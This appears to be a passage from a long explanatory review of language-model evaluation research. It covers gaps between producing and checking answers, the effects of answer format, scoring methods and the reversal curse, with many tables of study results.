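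The last column removes this advantage, because a model that guesses accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For five of the six models, the result is within five points of the share of answers they produce correctly. On average, guessing could therefore account for most of the accuracy gap in these models.

Guessing can't explain the whole pattern. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones, a difference of 68 points, but produced only 50% of the scores. Its averages for checking and producing were equal across all the data, so it must have done worse at checking than at producing elsewhere. The fine-tuned models also verified invented facts well above chance before they could produce them. The advantage in checking seems real for facts that a model has partly learned, but it's much smaller than the raw results suggest.

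Refusals also widen the gap. GPT 5.4 Nano declined most requests to produce the less covered facts, which may be sensible for a model that would nearly always be wrong. But none of the six models declined to check an answer. This was a problem for Nano, which accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the effect of size to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The smaller models rarely produced a right answer that the largest model in their family had missed. However, the comparison doesn't include small models trained without distillation, so it can't separate the effects of distillation and size.

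### Does an old answer survive in these models?

Davidson and colleagues looked for the "multi-verse" state outside the fine-tuning experiments using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the US. Only one song can hold each position in a given week, so a model that accepts two songs for the same position and week has made a mistake.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. According to the paper's regression, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks. The effect was strongest for songs one week away.

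This resembles the result for invented facts, but it could have a simpler cause. Gemini 3 Flash confused a week with the weeks after it about as often as with the weeks before it. A song from a later week isn't an old answer left over from before an update, so the model may just have trouble telling neighbouring weeks apart. More of GPT 5.4's mistakes were songs from earlier weeks, which fits the old-answer explanation better.

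### A disputed basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the accuracy gap with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013. Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the right one 50% of the time. They could instead ask it to verify each of their scores separately. It accepts a right score with probability 0.80 and rejects a wrong one with probability 0.88, so there are four possible outcomes:

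| | Rejects Bob's score | Accepts Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's score** | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| **Rejects Alice's score** | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

Alice wins about 70% of the time and Bob 2.4%. The dispute is unsettled in the remaining cases because the model accepts both scores (about 10%) or neither (17.6%).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the model's two judgments are independent. They may not be, since a model that has memorized the result will tend to judge both scores correctly. Without that assumption, the same two rates still favor Alice, who would win 68% to 80% of the time, compared with 0% to 12% for Bob. But the method only works because one of them already has the right score, so a user with no candidate score to check is left with the 50%.

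The odds change again if Alice and Bob consult different models. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT 5.4 overall. But when the two models disagreed about whether to accept a correct answer, GPT 5.4 was right in about 32% of cases. When they gave different answers and one was correct, the correct answer came from GPT 5.4 in about 15% of cases.

### The bias towards "yes"

Most of the models in the table accept right answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones. GPT 5.4 accepts 82% of right answers but rejects only 64% of wrong ones. The 18-point difference measures its bias towards "yes". The bias is about as large in the two smaller GPT models. In the Gemini family, it is absent from the largest model and reaches 22 points in the smallest.

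Davidson and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from low to medium affected the two model families differently. The GPT models accepted more answers, both right and wrong. GPT 5.4 Mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for right answers and from 46% to 57% for wrong ones. The smallest Gemini model lost its bias, but only because it accepted fewer right answers as well. Overall accuracy in checking changed by no more than four points in any model, and the ability to produce answers hardly changed. The researchers did not test high effort.

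This bias can make a model seem more accurate at checking answers than at producing them. GPT 5.4 Mini at medium effort produced the right answer 31% of the time. A tester who showed it only right answers would see it accept 91% of them and might conclude that it is 60 points better at checking. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its checking accuracy is 67%, which reduces the gap to 36 points. Subtracting the share of wrong answers it accepts (57%) from the share of right ones (91%) leaves 34 points, barely more than the 31% it can produce.

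How much the bias matters to a user depends on how often the user is wrong. Let α be the share of wrong answers among those that people ask a model to check. The model's accuracy is then:

(1 − α) × (share of right answers it accepts) + α × (share of wrong answers it rejects)

If one proposal in ten is wrong, GPT 5.4 Mini at medium effort judges about 86% of the proposals correctly, but a program that always replied "yes" would score 90%. If nine in ten are wrong, the model's accuracy drops to about 48%. Davidson and colleagues therefore take a model's accuracy and subtract the score for always replying "yes" or always replying "no", whichever is higher, before they call the model useful as a checker.

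Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows how a model can settle on an answer without recalling the fact. In one reply about a 2002 lottery draw, it accepted the numbers in the prompt because, it wrote, statements in such prompts often match the record. In another reply, it wrote that the numbers were probably made up to test it.

### Judging a sentence and choosing its words

A fairer comparison would make both tasks equally easy to guess. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, included one such test in a study of 14 models. The test concerns small words whose use depends on shared knowledge. People say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" would sound odd. In one version, the model filled a gap in a German sentence by choosing between two given words, such as "the" and "a". In the other, it judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate.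 A random guess is right half the time in both versions.

| | Chooses the right word | Judges the sentence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 96% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 86% |

Ten of the 14 models were better at judging, by margins of 2 to 71 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the four that were better at choosing. The weaker models strongly favored "a" and often wrote it where "the" was needed, but they usually identified the error when given the completed sentence.

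The study's other two tasks show how guessing can inflate the apparent advantage of judging. In one, models either completed a logical conclusion with a colour or judged whether a finished conclusion was true or false. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3% correctly and judged 51% correctly, but random guessing would score about 50% on the judgments. GPT-4.1 completed 69% correctly but judged only 41% correctly, while GPT-5 made no mistakes in either form. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on this task mean little because the scoring program could read only 5% of its judgments.

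The remaining task used questions that contain a false assumption. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B challenged the assumption in 2% of its own answers and correctly judged whether an answer had challenged it 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random among the three labels. The judging prompt also pointed out the false assumption, while the model had to notice it on its own when writing an answer. On the same set, GPT-4o was slightly better at writing answers than at judging them (84% against 78%), but on a harder set it was clearly better at judging (63% against 38%).

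### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have used one name for three different gaps. The factual gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it, a distinction psychologists also draw in people. The computational gap is between finding a solution, such as a working program, and testing it. The aesthetic gap concerns quality that nobody can measure objectively, as when a reader admires Shakespeare's prose but could not write it. They class the tasks in *The Generative AI Paradox* separately from their own factual questions, so both findings could be true.

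These categories are useful, but they don't predict which ability will be stronger. The Shakespeare example suggests that judging good writing is easier than producing it, yet West and colleagues found that models were worse at judging than people who wrote no better than the models did. Davidson and colleagues say it is an open question why the gaps can point in opposite directions.

The design of the tests explains more of the difference. In a dialogue task, a model can write any of many acceptable replies, but when it has to pick from a list, only the reference answer counts. A basketball game has only one final score, so producing it is harder and recognising it may be easier. GPT-4's score for picking the right summary fell from 100% to 19% when the wrong candidates were more similar to the right one. A tester can therefore make the same model look better at producing or at checking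 by choosing different questions and wrong answers. When results are corrected for guessing and not compared with human performance, the evidence suggests that models are better at checking mainly on facts they have only partly learned and on tasks with precise requirements that are hard to meet.

### Is finding a solution provably harder than checking it?

Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems, finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. They refer to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Nobody has settled that question, so "provably" is too strong.

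P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. But nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist, and there is one if P equals NP. The post called the question of whether P equals NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

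A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would, if true, imply that P does not equal NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true/false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis states that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero.

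OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm's running time is roughly 2 raised to a multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), an exponent that eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

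The refutation doesn't make solutions any easier to find in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold in memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

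For many puzzles and programs, checking a solution is easier than any known way of finding one, though nobody has proved that it must be. Even a proof would have little bearing on most of the questions in these studies, because P versus NP is about how the work grows as problems get larger. It gives no reason to expect a gap in difficulty for 7+8, which is easy both to calculate and to check, and it can't show whether a model uses different circuits for the two tasks. Recalling the capital of France doesn't require a search through possible solutions.

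## Why do answers change between multiple choice, free text and yes/no?

Producing an answer and checking one are different tasks, but a model's answers can also change when only the question format differs. Three studies from 2026 measured this by giving the same models the same questions in multiple choice and in free text, and their results differ on which format is easier.

### The same question in two formats

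Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about the day's BBC News stories. On one day in April 2026, they asked each question both with five answer options and without any, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with options and 70–71% of the time without them, depending on which of three models graded the replies. Every chatbot did worse without options, by 11 percentage points (Gemini 3 Pro) to 22 (GPT-4o mini), but their ranking stayed the same.

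Results on harder medical questions were mixed. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on real patient cases. Six cases appeared in both formats, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts.

| Case | Systems passing in multiple choice | Systems passing in free text | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease of the neck | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
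| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 |
| Failed knee repair | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 |
| Hip fracture | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 |
| Multiple leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 |
| Deformity in a child | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| Total | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 16 |

Of the 16 changed verdicts, ten were passes only in free text and six only in multiple choice. Six of the ten came from the neck case. Without that case, the count would be four for free text and six for multiple choice.

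In the study by Sharma and colleagues, each system answered each version only once, so some verdicts may have changed by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts (25–53%) therefore doesn't establish that the format effect is real, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that it does because the interval excludes zero. Chance is less likely to explain the neck case, in which six of the seven systems changed in the same direction. The grading also differed between formats. A free-text answer passed if it amounted to acceptable care, while a multiple-choice answer needed both the one designated option and sound reasoning.

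In the third study, the direction depended on the model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 60 patient descriptions. The models had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department. Each description was identical in both formats, and the multiple-choice prompt only added the list of options and an instruction to pick a letter.

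| | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | +16.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | −10.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 points |

The differences for the two Gemma models are statistically significant (*p* = 0.031 for each), but the difference for Qwen is not (*p* = 0.45). Larger models can show the effect too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own that tested models on an asthma emergency, with 25 responses per condition. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0–24% of responses when they had to pick a letter and in 100% when they could write freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter.

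### Clues in the options

When a model is given a list of options and one of them is right, it can find the answer by ruling out the others. In the news study, chatbots scored 71% in free text and 86.9% when choosing from five options. Guessing at random on the questions they missed in free text would have raised their score to only about 77%. Assuming they kept every answer they had right in free text, they must have picked the right option for about 55% of the questions they had missed.

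Suzgun and colleagues also tested the models with web search switched off. The events had happened after the models' training, yet the models still chose the right option 51–61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. They must have inferred many answers from general knowledge and from the wording of the questions and options.

Multiple-choice options can also help correct a search that went wrong. In one example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that finds only the English sources will give the wrong figure in free text. In multiple choice, that figure isn't among the options, which may lead the chatbot to correct it.

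Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) found that models can solve some multiple-choice items without seeing the question, once they have seen a few examples (cited in Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*). Similarly, Griot and colleagues (2025) found that models outscored physicians on multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine (cited in Fraile Navarro and colleagues). Nobody could have known the answers, so the models must have used superficial clues.

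Length is one such clue. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen answer options from MMLU without changing the questions. For example, "Paris" might gain a phrase about the city's art and cuisine. The table shows accuracy when they lengthened either the right option or one wrong option.

| | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
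|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

All the models tested favoured longer options, and the smaller models did so most strongly. Padding an option to make it longer also made it more detailed, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of detail. In a manual check of 100 rewritten items, only one had changed in meaning.

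Options can also lead a model away from an answer it has already worked out. Song and colleagues gave five models 300 school maths problems, with "Something else" as the last of five options. When one of the listed numbers was right, GPT-3.5 chose it 83.7% of the time. When the right number was missing, it correctly chose "Something else" only 16.7% of the time. Its written working was correct in about 80% of cases both times, so arithmetic errors don't explain the drop. The models often chose the listed number closest to their own result. This occasionally helps, because a model with a slightly wrong result can still choose the right option. GPT-4o, however, correctly chose "Something else" 97.7% of the time.

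Models are especially likely to choose a wrong option when it matches a mistake they tend to make. Several of the wrong options in *ClinEdge* were answers that systems had given in free text.

### Letters and positions

A model may also favour a letter or a position in the list, regardless of the option's content. Researchers test for this by shuffling the options. If a model keeps choosing B after the content of B changes, it is responding to the letter rather than following the content.

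In the triage study, Gemma 3 4B was right in free text but wrong in multiple choice in 14 cases. In all of them, it picked B (see a doctor within weeks) when the right answer was C (within 24–48 hours). Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the four recommendations. The model chose the same recommendation 64% of the time and the same letter no more often than chance, so it had no general preference for the letter B.

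Yet shuffling the answer letters raised its average accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score of 71.7%. The original assignment of letters happened to lower this model's score. A researcher who used only that assignment would report a 17-point gap between multiple choice and free text, but the gap is about two points when averaged over the other assignments. The other two models still scored 5–7 points higher in multiple choice after shuffling.

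Content may hardly affect the answers of very small models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a political questionnaire and rearranged the answer options so that any fixed preference for a position in the list would cancel out. Gemma 3 1B's answers then leaned left or libertarian exactly 50% of the time, as they would if the model had picked by position or at random. The other models' answers leaned that way more often, up to 71% of the time for Gemma 3 27B.

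### What changes inside the model

The triage study also looked for the format effect inside the three models. The format might change how a model represents the patient's case or how it turns that representation into an answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features respond to a recognisable subject, such as medicine. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the features whether the patient needed emergency care. The next table gives each probe's score, which is the probability that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

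| | While reading the case | Just before answering, multiple choice | Just before answering, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

While the models read the case, the probes identified emergencies almost perfectly in both formats. The study's design guarantees most of this similarity. Models read from left to right, so the options, which came after the case, couldn't affect how the models represented it.

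Just before the answer, the score was lower by about the same amount in both formats, so the drop can't explain why the answers differed between them.

Other evidence does point to the moment when the model picks a letter. The medical features the researchers had identified were active while the models read the case and inactive just before they picked a letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the list of options accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the choice of letter, by a linear estimate. For the 12B model, the researchers also used a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. In all 60 cases, its descriptions were mainly about the medical case during reading and mainly about the multiple-choice task just before the answer, with the medical content secondary.

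These are correlations. Switching off or strengthening features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B changed at most two of the 60 answers. The results fit the idea that the format affects the choice of answer more than the reading of the case, but they don't identify the mechanism.

### Verdicts that come before the working

A model that begins its response with "True" has given its answer before working through the problem. It may then solve the problem correctly and contradict that answer, but testers score the first answer. Song and colleagues noticed that models often responded to true/false questions in this order, so they added an instruction to solve the problem first.

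The next table shows how often GPT-3.5 accepted the right answer to a maths problem.

| | "True or False" | "Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| Question ("Is the answer 15?"), no further instruction | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Question, with an instruction to solve first | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Statement ("The answer is 15"), no further instruction | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| Statement, with an instruction to solve first | 82.3% | 87.7% |

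For questions, replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" lowered the model's score by 27 points when it could answer at once, but hardly at all when it had to solve the problem first. For statements, the same replacement lowered the score by 15 points when the model could answer at once and raised it by five when it had to solve the problem first.

When Gemma 7B judged answers immediately, it accepted 98% of right answers but rejected only 10% of wrong ones. It answered "true" to nearly everything, so its verdicts revealed little about whether an answer was right. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the gap between the two rates from 88 points to 13. But this instruction doesn't always help. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gap grew from 11 points to 35.

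Yes/no questions also remove the chance to compare. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by rating Paris above Berlin, but in a yes/no test it has to accept Paris and reject Berlin, and it may say "true" twice if it finds both plausible. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference using pairs of statements, one true and one false, and the model had to judge both correctly. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time in either format. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 84.7% in multiple choice and 59.5% on the pairs.

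GPT-4o got 56.8% of the questions right in both formats, 27.9% right only in multiple choice, and 2.7% right only as statements. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the study excluded models trained to reason at length, so the gap may be much smaller in current models that work through a problem before answering.

### Scoring by letter or by likelihood

The scoring method can change the result even when nobody intends to change the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two common methods in 22 open models. They give this question as an example:

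Which option best describes a renewable energy source?
A. Coal
B. Oil
C. Solar
D. Natural Gas

Letter-based scoring is the first-token method described earlier. The prompt lists all four options, and the model gets the point if "C" is the most probable letter.

Likelihood-based scoring compares the probabilities of the full options. Lee and colleagues put only the question in the prompt, so the options never appear side by side in the model's input. Suppose "Solar" is a single token with probability 0.02, while "Natural" has probability 0.004 and "Gas" follows it with probability 0.5. "Natural Gas" then has probability 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, so "Solar" is ten times as likely.

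But Lee and colleagues apply the usual correction for length, dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens:

- Solar: ln(0.02) / 1 = −3.9
- Natural Gas: ln(0.002) / 2 = −3.1

The program now records "Natural Gas" because that option has the higher score. "Gas" is easy to predict after "Natural", which raises the option's average. The same model could get this question right when scored by letter or raw likelihood, but wrong when scored by adjusted likelihood.

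Neither method is better overall. The table gives average accuracy over the 22 models on four of the eight benchmarks.

| | By letter | By likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Exam questions often ask "Which of the following…", which makes little sense without the options. HellaSwag items are unfinished passages. In one, a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down, and the model has to choose what he does next. A language model's basic training is to continue text, so likelihood scoring suits this task. With letter scoring, the average model scores only nine points above guessing. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed these differences but often didn't close them.

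The match also depends on when the program reads the letter. The large mismatches between first tokens and written replies, such as the 51.4% for Llama2-7B-Chat, arose because the program read a letter before the model had written anything. Debevc and colleagues let the model write its reply first, then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The answer this gave matched the position in the reply in 95.0% of cases where both were clear. Agreement was lower in the smallest models, at 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B and 88.0% for Gemma 3 4B.

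### Asking for JSON

Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Instead of "oak", the model writes {"word": "oak"}. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether using JSON changes the answer itself. The prompts had many valid answers, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word", so the test examined the models' preferences rather than their accuracy.

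Asking for JSON made the models' answers more alike. When told to "Pick a word", models chose "serendipity" in 41% of ordinary answers and 64% of JSON answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Over all 31 prompts, Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of other models' answers that match it (slightly adjusted to avoid zeros). Average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. This is a modest effect, roughly the difference between an answer that matches 29% of other models' answers and one that matches 33%. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a statistically significant change, all towards more common answers.

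Individual answers could change completely. Parikh selected 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave the same unusual answer in ordinary chat, then asked each question 20 more times in both chat and JSON. JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of the cases, and the repetition rules out chance as the explanation. Some models also repeatedly gave answers in JSON that they never gave in chat. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON.

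Among other data notations, XML had a similar effect to JSON, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect. Putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh thinks the main cause is training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON, but the test couldn't separate this from what models learn from JSON in their general training text. Asking for JSON was enough to produce the effect, and forcing valid JSON during decoding made little further difference.

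Researchers disagree about whether JSON also makes models less accurate. Parikh cites a study in which Tam and colleagues found lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, and a reply in which Kurt attributes the loss to the prompts and the program that extracted the answers.

### Opinions and values

If a model's answer to an opinion question changes with the format, the change can mislead anyone who wants to know what views the model will express, even though the question has no correct answer.

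Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned", with four answer options and no neutral one. When the researchers only listed the options, one version of GPT-3.5 picked an option for just one of the 62 statements. They then told the models that they had to pick, adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. In the free-text version, they asked for something like a blog post that took a clear stance.

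Across ten wordings in each format, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text on any statement.

Such a one-sided change suggests that the formats affected the models' willingness to agree, not only their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, adds free-text questions to its test because a habit of agreeing can distort answers on an agree/disagree scale. Debevc and colleagues worked out this questionnaire's scoring rules and found that agreement moves the social score in one direction for 31 statements and in the other for only 12. A model that simply agreed less often would therefore appear to change its position on social issues.

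This can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the changes on economic statements went from left to right, even though those statements are balanced (nine in each direction). But with only 18 statements, this is weak evidence of a political shift.

Debevc and colleagues used the questionnaire again in September 2026, with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They compared choosing an option directly with writing a reply before choosing. In ordinary chat, writing first moved the average position 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, on scales from −10 to +10. Both shifts could be due to chance. With Qwen's reasoning mode switched on, the shifts grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt settings per model were identical in both formats, and the reasoning mode also used different sampling settings.

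These results seem to show less change than those of 2024, but the tests aren't equivalent. The newer models still had to end their answers with one of four options, and changes on individual statements can cancel out in an average.

The problem also occurs outside political questionnaires. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares multiple choice, rating scales and free text in three small models. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. The question is who is bad at maths, and the benchmark counts "the boy" as correct.

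| | Multiple choice | Agreement that the boy is bad at maths (1 to 5) | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Undetermined | 1 (strongly disagree) | The boy |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The girl | 3 | Neither |
| Mistral 7B | The boy | 2 | The text doesn't directly say |

None of the three models gave the same answer in every format. Across the full set of questions, the format changed how biased the models appeared and sometimes reversed their ranking.

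Studies disagree on how the format shifts measured values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which forced choices became almost random after correction for the order and labels of the options. It cites another in which cultural patterns grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found answers fairly consistent across formats.

### What the model knows and how the answer is read

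These effects are easiest to tell apart by what the researchers kept fixed. If they read the same reply in two ways and get different results, as with first-token mismatch, the difference comes from the reading and isn't evidence about the model's knowledge. Differences between letter-based and likelihood-based scoring are harder to classify because the prompt changes too. The 36-point difference on HellaSwag comes partly from how the program reads the answer and partly from whether the prompt includes the options.

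If answers are read the same way and only the prompt changes, the model itself has responded differently, but its knowledge may still be the same. GPT-3.5 solved about 80% of the maths problems whether or not the right number was on the list, so when it failed to pick "Something else", it had already found the answer but didn't select the matching option. Moving only the answer letters raised Gemma 3 4B's triage score by 15 points without adding to its medical knowledge.

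The chatbots in the news study may have scored higher on multiple choice than on free text because they had partial knowledge, enough to reject four wrong answers, or because they found clues in the wording. Comparing the two formats can't show which explanation is right. A tester could find out by hiding the question, changing the wrong options or making all the options the same length. If the model still chooses correctly when the options are equally plausible, partial knowledge becomes the better explanation.

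A correct free-text answer to a specific question, such as an exact figure, is stronger evidence of knowledge than a correct multiple-choice answer because it is harder to guess, but a wrong one is weaker evidence of ignorance because the same model may choose the right answer from a list. Opinion questions and prompts such as "Pick a word" have no right answer, so a result describes what the model tends to say in that format.

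## Why can a model that learned "A is B" fail to answer "B is A"?

Reversing a question changes which half of the fact is the answer, whereas switching from multiple choice to free text keeps the answer the same. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They tested it by teaching models invented facts in one order and by asking existing models about real families.

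### Invented people

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about made-up people so that they could control the order in which the model read each fact. Thirty facts put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another 30 put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

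The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in both directions, using new wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly a matter of scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

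A model could score zero and still have partly learned the reversed fact. If training had raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still have written something else. So the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 fine-tuned models they tested (four sizes, three training runs each). The random name was slightly more likely in 11 of them. All 12 models learned the same facts, so these results aren't independent, but they give no sign of partial learning.

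The failure persisted when the researchers varied the training settings, when they used a Llama model instead of GPT-3, and when they enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. They also found it when they trained Llama models on instructions for answering questions. Models whose instructions gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") later answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Models whose instructions gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question") answered under 7% correctly.

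### Celebrities and their parents

In a test on real families, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

These two percentages cover different sets of questions, though they are often quoted together. The 33% comes only from pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so its score for naming the parent on those pairs is 100% by construction. The scoring also differed. A parent may have several children, so the researchers asked for a child ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once.

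A larger problem is that the famous person in every pair is the child. Many texts about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name her son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-4 failed, which would make the failure a case of the reversal curse. But they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text, and they call their conclusions from this test tentative. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 had read too little about Mary Lee Pfeiffer to answer any question about her, whatever the word order.

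GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The celebrity test makes it plausible that the failure affects real-world knowledge, but the tests with invented people are much stronger evidence of its cause.

### Reversing a fact in the context

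The same models can reverse a sentence when it is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues put one of their invented facts in GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. Three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.7% in the other.

A model can answer in either direction when the fact is in its context, because attention heads can carry information from either the name or the description to the end of the question. If the context contains only the description, the model has to get the name from its weights, using only the links that training has built. A chatbot with web search can therefore avoid the problem if it finds a page that states the fact in either order.

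Models have to learn even how to reverse a relationship stated in the prompt. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with invented names. It completed 6% correctly, and 99% after further training on 50,000 groups of invented people whose relationships appeared in both directions.

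### What one training step changes

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. In "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", the name comes first, so the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

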